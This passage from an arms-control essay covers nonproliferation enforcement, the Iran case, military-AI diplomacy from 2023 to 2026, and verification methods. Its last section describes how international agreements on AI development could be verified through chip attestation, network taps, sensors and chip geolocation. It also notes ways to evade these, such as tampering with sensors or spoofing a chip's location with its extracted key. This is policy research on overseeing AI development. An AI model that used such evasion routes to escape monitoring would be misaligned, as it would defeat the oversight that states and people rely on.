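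Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. China then sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an older contract allowed the sale. Since 2009, Pakistan has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, citing the advantage the exemption gives India. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China led the opposition, objecting that India had not signed the NPT. India also stayed out of the 2017 negotiations on the ban treaty, which would have applied the same rule to every state. Its officials said, fairly, that disarmament talks needed all the nuclear powers, but staying out also let India avoid a difficult choice.

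### Who gets punished

Exemptions such as India's suggest that powerful states punish their enemies and excuse their friends. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* offers another explanation. Eighteen states besides the five recognised nuclear powers have sought nuclear weapons since 1940, and governments deciding whether to punish one of them, Kaplow argues, look at which other nuclear agreements it has joined. Kaplow argues that they see membership in many agreements as a sign that the violator mostly supports the rules, can be talked out of its programme, and would be less dangerous if it succeeded.

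Treaties can reveal this when some are stricter than others. If there are three agreements, each stricter than the last, a state that joins only the weakest differs visibly from one that joins them all. Observers would learn almost nothing about the members of a single weak treaty that everyone joined. Kaplow uses 22 real agreements to give each country a yearly score. Some agreements can count for more than others, because joining the NPT may reveal something different from joining a convention on spent fuel.

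Kaplow then examines states that had or were pursuing nuclear weapons between 1957 and 2001. Those with higher scores were less likely to face sanctions or plans to attack their nuclear sites. This contradicts a common legal view that a state that signs a treaty and cheats deserves harsher treatment than one that never signed.

The evidence on force is limited because the data contain only 15 pairs of states in which one attacked the other's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. When Kaplow counts only attacks that took place, the effect is no longer significant. The finding is therefore better evidence about sanctions and planning than about which countries are attacked.

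An excluded state can also point out that the United States, which does much of the enforcing, fell from 27th place on these scores in 1990 to 111th in 2010, because other countries kept joining agreements while its own score barely changed. In 1990 only four countries scored lower than India. A government that openly refuses an agreement it considers unfair lowers its score, while one that signs everything and cheats in secret may look like a supporter. If enforcers do reason this way, they give some protection to secret cheating like Iraq's and Libya's, and less to open refusal like India's.

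Friendship with powerful states still helps explain how the rules are enforced. Israel has stayed outside the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on it, and the United States would veto them. Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention for thirty years because of Israel's position, even though refusing has hurt its standing and limited its trade in some chemicals. Egypt also walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013 because the planned Middle East conference had not been held, but that was mostly a bargaining move, and it returned to later meetings.

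### What Iran and its opponents say the Iranian case proves

Iran, a member of the NPT since 1970, hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which imposed sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and admit more inspectors. The other parties lifted most of the sanctions.

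Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits. Donald Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal ignored Iran's missiles, and that sanctions relief helped Iran fund its allies abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while it asked European governments to make up for its losses, then exceeded them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons usually require.

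Invented numbers can illustrate how the American exit weakened the case for restraint. Suppose Iran gains 5 from restraint if the United States keeps its word, loses 3 if it doesn't, and gains 1 from continuing its programme. If Iranian leaders think there is an 80% chance that the United States will keep its word, restraint is worth 3.4 to them. If they lower that to 40%, restraint is worth only 0.2, so they would rather continue the programme. Better inspection of Iran would not change this result, because the doubt is about whether the United States will keep its promise.

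On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A second American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In September, with that war still going on, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

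The American ambassador to the IAEA, speaking for the United States, Britain, France and Germany, said that "safeguards obligations are not optional" (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On this view, Iran has hidden nuclear work for decades, and a treaty that tolerates this will not restrain anyone. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman answered that Iran had committed no breach and that the supposed non-compliance "stems from the U.S. and Israeli attacks" (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was physically impossible. Russia and China joined Iran in objecting that the referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical question, much as Russia had objected when chemical weapons inspectors gained the power to name culprits.

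The June 2025 finding came before the bombing, so the attacks cannot have caused that breach. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect are left over from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Arms Control Today also dates a finding of non-compliance to June 2026, and links it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites or to update its reports. Iran's explanation is much stronger for that finding, although bomb damage would not have prevented it from updating its reports.

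Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since. The attacks damaged the plants, but they also ended the monitoring that could have shown where the uranium went. In the formal models, this means the attackers reduced Iran's capacity but also lowered *p*, their chance of noticing what Iran did next.

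Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers sent a bill to the board in September. On 23 November the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026) quoted the head of a parliamentary committee as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the leadership. So far this looks like bargaining, because a threat to leave is useful only until Iran carries it out, and the Iranian president said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. But Iran has already suffered heavily for shutting out inspectors, so its leaders may also intend to leave.

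Other governments can draw two lessons from Iran and North Korea. One is to avoid an attack like the one on Iran by staying far below 60% enrichment and having no undeclared sites. The other is to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a bomb, since North Korea did so and has not been attacked. The first lesson is better for most states because few have enemies that would bomb them, but the second will tempt those that do.

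### China and the export clubs

China has tried to turn resentment of supplier groups into votes. In 2021 it proposed a General Assembly resolution urging states to promote technology transfers for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries, and to drop restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The Assembly adopted it that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Russia and Pakistan voted in favour, and the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union voted against. China brought the resolution back in 2022.

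Fewer than half of the 163 states that took a position voted yes. Most states buy advanced technology and have no seat in most supplier groups, so more of them would have voted yes if they had acted purely out of self-interest. Some buyers may value controls that keep dangerous equipment from their neighbours, and some may not have wanted to side with China against the United States. Risse's study of UN votes scored resolutions of this kind as weakening arms control.

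China objects most to the export control groups that it could not join, much as India did before 2008. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has since used the group's consensus rule to keep India out. It applied to the missile control group the same year, but the members turned it down.

Chinese diplomats have made a similar appeal on AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed technological barriers and exclusive blocs. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. It could attract much wider support than the 2021 text because it did not call on any state to sell anything. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive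 game for a few countries and companies.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. The American government has defended its own controls in much the same way. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, and it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website. Developing countries would therefore keep the kind of access they mostly use now. But Beijing alone would decide what to add to the list, and foreign buyers would have no more say in that than they have in Washington's decisions.

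### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

People in excluded states may disagree with the governments that speak for them. The best comparative evidence of public opinion on AI is *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from early 2025. Pew reports medians across countries.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|
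| Their own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

The EU's lead over the United States suggests that people do not simply trust whoever has the best technology, and that democracies do not all have the same reputation. Americans were divided, with 44% trusting their government to regulate AI and 47% not, while in India 89% trusted their own government to do so.

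These figures measure something narrower than perceived legitimacy. Someone may think the EU would regulate AI competently and still deny that it has any right to make rules for Kenya. About half of the 25 countries are in Europe or North America, where the EU is familiar, and Pew did not survey China, Iran or Pakistan. The interviews also took place more than a year before the American cut-off of June 2026, so they cannot show how it affected trust in the United States.

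The evidence on Iranian public opinion is mainly politicians' claims. *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state-run channel Press TV, attributes the claim in its headline to a senior member of parliament. The article is good evidence of what part of the government wants others to believe.

### Which grievances lead to refusal or exit

Excluded states complain most often about unequal rules, but these are a poor predictor of exit. All of the NPT's more than 180 non-nuclear members are bound by the same unequal rules, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Since they all share this grievance, it cannot explain why North Korea acted differently. Having had no say in the rules is also a poor predictor. Angola and dozens of other former colonies joined a treaty that others had written, and they have stayed in it.

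Inequality does make some states refuse new obligations. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked members to accept an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Brazil has declined, saying that it will not take on new duties while the nuclear powers neglect their duty to disarm. Brazil also wants to keep its centrifuge technology secret, which gives it a self-interested reason to refuse. Many other states that make the same complaint about disarmament have accepted the protocol.

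States are more likely to refuse a treaty when it favours a rival. India refused to join the NPT, which defines China, but not India, as a nuclear power. Egypt stays out of the Chemical Weapons Convention because of Israel, and Pakistan blocks a proposed treaty on fissile material because of India. In each case, the refusing state fears the country that the unequal rule favours. The rivalry may matter more than the unfairness, since governments seldom refuse a treaty because it favours a distant state.

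| State | Main grievance | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ban treaty members | Broken disarmament promise | Wrote a new treaty and stayed in the NPT |
| Brazil | Broken disarmament promise; technology to protect | Refused extra inspection and stayed in the NPT |
| India | Unequal rules that favoured China | Refused to join, then sought a place in the supplier group |
| Egypt | Tolerance of Israel's arsenal | Refused to join the chemical treaty |
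| Pakistan | India's exemption | Blocked talks on a new treaty |
| Iran | American exit from the 2015 deal; military attacks | Exceeded the deal's limits, shut out inspectors and threatened to leave the NPT |
| North Korea | American threats; collapse of a 1994 deal | Left the NPT |
| Ukraine | Russian invasion after a promise to respect its borders | Stayed in the NPT |

Promises broken by other states are prominent in the two cases closest to exit, Iran and North Korea, though both governments had also broken their own. North Korea froze its reactors in 1994 in return for fuel and new power stations. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea left the NPT the next year.

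Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to the view that broken promises cause states to leave the NPT. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise by invading in 2014 and again in 2022. Few states have a stronger grievance, but Ukraine has stayed in the treaty, and it depends on Western governments that would strongly oppose a Ukrainian bomb. North Korea had little trade or aid to lose when it left. Iran has already suffered renewed sanctions and two wars, so its opponents have fewer ways left to punish it for leaving.

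## Talks on military AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have not written a treaty on military AI. Instead, they have issued declarations, voted at the UN and described what their leaders agreed in private. This record shows what wording a government will accept while it distrusts other governments, and sometimes the exact word it refuses. It is much weaker evidence of what that government's armed forces do.

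### What "human control" would have to cover

The talks concern several uses of AI. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target on its own. For example, a drone whose radio link has been jammed can still dive at a vehicle that its software has picked out. Targeting and command software sifts images and intercepted messages and recommends what to strike, but leaves the attack to people. In nuclear command systems, AI could interpret warnings of an attack, advise a leader or, in the extreme case, start a launch.

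Most proposals ask for human control over these uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a position it repeated in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an army can satisfy without a person approving each attack. The choice of phrase affects weapons that already exist. The Phalanx gun on American warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Requiring a person to approve every shot would ban that mode. Requiring a person only to switch the weapon on would allow it, but would also permit a drone that hunts targets for hours.

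Human approval of an attack can be a very weak safeguard. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew. The computer had classified the plane as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. In 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing intelligence officers, reported that some had spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts check every target independently.

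Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in under six hours and catches perhaps 10 of the errors. If the officer instead spends 20 minutes on each and consults separate intelligence, he or she might catch 80, but the review takes 333 hours. A human decides in both cases, but the slower review loses most of the speed the army wanted from the software.

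An inspector would struggle to tell these two officers apart. A drone that waits for permission can look identical to one that doesn't, and a technician can change the setting in minutes. To learn how officers use targeting software, an inspector would need their orders, training and computer logs, but these would also reveal how the army finds its enemies. This is a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe's advice to limit behaviour instead of capability helps only a little, because inspectors can seldom tell from wreckage whether a person or a machine chose the target.

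### Voluntary declarations lose their main sponsor

Governments began with non-binding texts. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. At the same summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators not to trust the software too much, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not provide for inspections or require states to report what they have done.

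| Text | Date | States endorsing | Powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Russia, which the hosts did not invite; Israel attended but did not sign |
| US-led Political Declaration | Revised text, November 2023 | About 30 at first; 54 by March 2024; 58 by late 2024 | China, Russia and India |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | China attended but did not endorse; Russia, again not invited |
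| REAIM text, A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | The United States and China; Russia |

The numbers measure support for different texts, so the fall from 61 to 35 exaggerates how many governments changed their minds about AI. Some delegates in Spain said that states hesitated to sign because they were uncertain about relations between Europe and Washington. The text itself required little. It affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged states to share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", so a state could sign it and share nothing.

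The American refusal still matters because the United States had started the Political Declaration and endorsed both earlier summit texts. The presidency changed hands between those endorsements and the refusal, so the Chinese government could reasonably conclude that an American endorsement lasts only about as long as the administration that gives it.

Nuclear weapons caused difficulty even in these voluntary texts. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States put the same wording in the first version of its Political Declaration but removed it from the November 2023 version. The Seoul blueprint included it, and China did not endorse that text. China may have had other objections to a document drafted largely by American allies, but its later agreement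 with the United States used narrower wording.

### What treaty supporters asked for in Geneva

Talks on binding rules took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single party can block a decision. Its parties had last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. In 2023 they told a group of experts to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group's Dutch chair then spent more than two years revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

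Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposal did not name any weapons to ban. It would instead have built on the elements that the experts had agreed in September. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

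Supporters knew they had to address distrust between states as well as the danger to civilians. At a forum in New York in September, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, asked for rules that would preserve human control "while assuring states that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The seven-state proposal left negotiators to work out how to give that assurance.

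More states supported negotiations than supported specific terms for them. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling on the conference to move to negotiations on "an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. About 100 states wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Fifty signed a call for a strict negotiating mandate, and about a dozen supported the one-year deadline. Some governments may have agreed with statements they did not sign, but the pattern suggests that many of the 163 supported talks without being committed to a particular result. Voting for the talks also carried little risk, because every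 state would keep a veto in them.

### Positions of the United States and Russia

The United States and Russia wanted discussions rather than negotiations, and voluntary guidelines rather than a protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, says the United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. American diplomats have argued since at least 2018 that those laws already apply to autonomous weapons and that better guidance could spare civilians.

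Both arguments have some force. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a machine chose the target, and a precise machine may kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. But the laws of war contain little about how long an officer must look at a screen before approving a strike. Two armies could follow the very different procedures in the earlier example and each sincerely call its own lawful. If each state sets its own controls, a rival also has no agreed standard to cite when it complains.

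American policy has hardened. In 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which called only for a report on states' views. The 2026 resolution called for more, so the two votes are not perfectly comparable, but the American withdrawal from the REAIM process also suggests a harder policy.

### How the democracies divided

Democracies took nearly every available position. The United States and Israel voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico joined the 50-state call for a mandate, but Britain did not. India, which has long called a binding treaty premature, voted against the first resolution in 2023. Risse found that, on average, more democratic states give more support to conventional arms control. In these talks, the exceptions include some democracies with advanced weapons industries.

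The British position goes against public opinion. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The institute chose the question, and respondents may not have considered what would happen if Russia refused to sign. Even so, few governments have ignored such a large majority on an arms control question with so little political consequence. This is consistent with Fuhrmann and Berejikian's finding that electoral mandates constrain leaders on nuclear weapons less than legislatures and courts do.

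### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and some of the account comes from talk in the corridors, but the changes in wording are specific:

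1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant.
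4. During the night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 am, the draft said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The fifth draft no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia still refused it. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to agree to negotiations of any kind. Such a claim is useful in bargaining whether or not it is true, because the other side can't persuade someone who has no power to agree. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text throughout the week, though the last objections in Løvold's account came from Russia.

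The parties have two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. The Associated Press reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so a mandate to produce the instrument itself is a small advance. It does not make a treaty much more likely, because Russia or the United States can still block a legally binding instrument in 2028.

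Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the convention. Governments have done this before, with the landmine ban of 1997 and the nuclear ban of 2017. A majority could write binding rules without waiting for Russia, and the rules might make autonomous attacks on people harder to defend politically. But Russia would probably stay out, as it did with the landmine ban, and states that feared it would have the same reason to leave that Poland and the Baltic states had when they left that ban.

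### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made their few commitments on military AI directly to each other. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting.

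The Lima phrase covers less than the Seoul wording, which China did not endorse. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the warning upwards, a human leader would still have made "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, so the Lima pledge would have been kept. The Seoul wording also covers actions that inform the decision, so replacing Petrov with software might have broken it.

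When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, takes these details from a White House fact sheet and notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The United States thus offered its main rival a way to ask about AI incidents three months after its export directive had cut off its allies without offering them one.

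The latest commitment has the weakest documentation. On 20 November, the day after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes neither an agreed text nor a Chinese official. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement in even a single drone strike, while the second would allow thousands of strikes without it as long as a general had ordered the campaign.

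| Commitment | What is written down | Who reports it | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | A sentence in each government's summary | Both | Very little, because launch procedures are secret |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | A White House fact sheet | The United States in detail | Whether officials meet |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Announcements, without a public definition of an incident | Both | Each government can test whether the other answers |
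| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No text quoted | Bessent | Nothing until the two sides agree on the words |

Bessent's broader version, in which the two presidents agreed that a person must take part in every military decision, is hard to accept. The night after he spoke, the American delegation in Geneva was resisting binding rules on weapons that attack without human intervention. If the presidents had made that agreement, the United States could have proposed its wording to the other 126 parties. The narrower version is consistent with both events.

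The incident channel is the easiest of these promises to test, but officials may not answer when the other side calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow sent hourly test messages over their hotline. A similar routine would show that the AI channel works technically, but only an incident would show whether officials will use it when the truth is embarrassing.

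### Norms or cheap talk?

Sceptics say that governments give up nothing by making such pledges. A government can sign the Political Declaration without changing its plans or submitting to inspection. Even the nuclear pledge may only describe what leaders already want, since few would let a computer make the most important decision of their lives. If so, the gain from cheating, *G* in the earlier formula, is close to zero, so the promise is believable without inspection but changes little.

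The gain is sometimes larger. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a few officers in a bunker could order retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to automate retaliation. A public promise might make its officials hesitate, though outsiders would have no way to know whether it had.

The temptation to break a pledge is much larger on the battlefield. A 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's drones found that AI guidance raised the share reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%, because jamming could no longer stop them in the last stretch. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army without AI guidance would need five times as many drones for the same number of hits. An army at war is therefore unlikely to keep an unverified pledge to give it up. Such a pledge might still limit how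 armies use the guidance, for example by requiring a person to choose the target before the radio link fails.

Governments fight hard over the wording of pledges, which supports the view that pledges build norms. If the wording had no consequences, Russia could have accepted "negotiate" and then stalled for two years, and the United States could have signed the text in A Coruña and ignored it. Both apparently thought the words would make later demands harder to refuse. This is good evidence that pledges can constrain governments. The same caution creates a selection problem like the one in research on treaties. Governments sign the pledges they expect to be harmless and refuse the others, so the existing pledges are likely to be the ones that constrain their signatories least.

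A norm should also last. The United States and China supported human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, but negotiators removed or weakened the language on it in the draft of the NPT review conference in May 2026. The American endorsements of 2023 and 2024 did not last beyond a change of president. The case for norms is weaker because there is no public example of a major military power giving up a useful autonomous weapon in response to one of these texts, and because governments seldom publish the legal reviews that could show others what they rule out.

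## Technical trials of inspection without disclosure

None of the pledges on military AI comes with a way to check it, partly because a thorough inspection would expose too much. Engineers have tried to ease this transparency–security trade-off with instruments that show an inspector only whether a state is complying. Simple versions exist, such as the scanner American inspectors used at a Soviet missile plant. Engineers have tested more advanced ones on dummy weapons and single computer chips, but no treaty yet uses them to identify warheads or monitor AI data centres.

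### How an information barrier works

An inspector can measure the radiation from a sealed container to find out whether it holds a nuclear warhead. The full measurement would also reveal how much plutonium the weapon contains, how pure it is and perhaps its shape, which no owner will share. An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives the inspector a yes-or-no answer and hides the data behind it. A typical measurement would work like this:

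1. The two sides agree on a test. For example, the object must contain plutonium with less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, a mixture suited to weapons.
2. The host places the closed container next to a detector in a shielded cabinet.
3. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which differ from one isotope to another.
4. A processor in the cabinet compares the readings with the agreed test. No screen, cable or radio link carries the readings out.
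5. A green light shows that the object passed, or a red light that it failed. The device then erases the readings.

A host could pass this test with a lump of weapons-grade plutonium and keep the warhead. A test that compares the object with a warhead both sides accept as genuine is harder to fool, but the two sides must agree on how to find a genuine one. Inspectors might pick it at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to arm those with fakes.

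### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began working on warhead inspection in 2007. The NPT forbids Britain to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so the Norwegians could not learn anything about warhead design. In June 2009 they held an exercise in Norway with their roles reversed. Norwegians played hosts from the fictional nuclear-armed state of Torland, and British specialists played inspectors from Luvania, a fictional state without nuclear weapons. The weapon was a mock bomb with radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

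The inspectors followed the bomb through its dismantling with seals, records and radiation checks. The radiation checks used an information barrier that the two countries had designed together around a germanium gamma-ray detector. In 2010 Britain hosted a second exercise, on how much access inspectors could safely be given to a weapons site. The exercises showed how inspectors could keep track of an object they were not allowed to see. They could not establish that the object was a real weapon at the start, and a plutonium test would not establish this either.

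The teams also did not settle how each side could trust the barrier. If the inspectors build it, the host will fear that it contains a hidden transmitter. If the host builds it, the inspectors will fear that it has a switch to turn the light green. Designing it together helps, but does not prove that the finished device matches the drawings.

One remedy is to build ten copies of the measuring device and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host has doctored one copy, the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of using it. If it has doctored all ten, they have a good chance of finding the change in the copies they dismantle. But the host will keep the copy that measured the warhead, because its memory may still hold secrets, so the inspectors can never take apart the device they relied on. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on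 the forum LessWrong, contends that decades of American–Russian talks never produced a chip design that both sides trusted.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret, based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto a bank of detectors. The host has secretly preloaded each detector with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would block.

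Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot and 600 at another. The host preloads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 400, so both finish at about 1,000. An inspector who sees 1,000 everywhere learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at the first spot, that detector will show 1,150. Random variation is typically about 32 counts, so the extra 150 are easy to see.

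The host might try to preload the detectors to match a fake. It must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the trusted warhead and which goes behind the object under test. A host that has doctored one set will escape detection half the time in one round, but only about 3% of the time over five rounds.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of this protocol in an experiment. The researchers compared arrangements of metal cubes instead of weapon parts. Their detectors used tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with.

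A fake might have the right shape but the wrong isotopes. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) therefore proposed using slower neutrons, because each isotope absorbs them at its own set of energies. That study relied on simulations, but *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested a similar method with a real neutron beam. The host adds a filter of secret composition, so inspectors measure only the filter and the object together and can at most work out their combined mass and isotopes. The measurements would take less than an hour, but the study covered plutonium parts from a disassembled weapon, not a whole warhead.

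The latest version replaces the digital processor with an analogue circuit. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built the circuit from separate components to count neutrons only in a few chosen energy ranges. Specialists from both sides could test these components one at a time, which they can't do with the billions of transistors on a modern chip. The circuit is only a proof of concept, and the two sides would still need a warhead they both accept as genuine.

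### Six layers of verification for AI

Trust in the equipment is an even bigger problem for AI, because the thing under inspection is itself made of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. The paper describes six layers of evidence, any one of which could in principle do the whole job:

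- Security features in the AI chips would sign a record of the programs, data and models that each chip used.
- Network taps would copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Sensors outside the chips would measure signals such as power use, while trusted computers re-ran samples of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward employees who reported violations.
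- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations by spying.

If three layers each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and the chances are independent, at least one will succeed 78% of the time. The chances may not be independent, since a state that can silence its engineers can also order them to tamper with the sensors. But tampering brings more people into the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of this work, fewer people will know enough to reveal a violation.

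In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start from what a treaty might need to establish: where AI chips are, whether known chips are training a large model, and whether safety tests used the real model. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

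Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, or they could locate each chip by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can make another computer answer in its place.

The table combines the options in these two reports with the state of testing in December 2026.

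| Method | What it can detect | What it may reveal | How ready it is |
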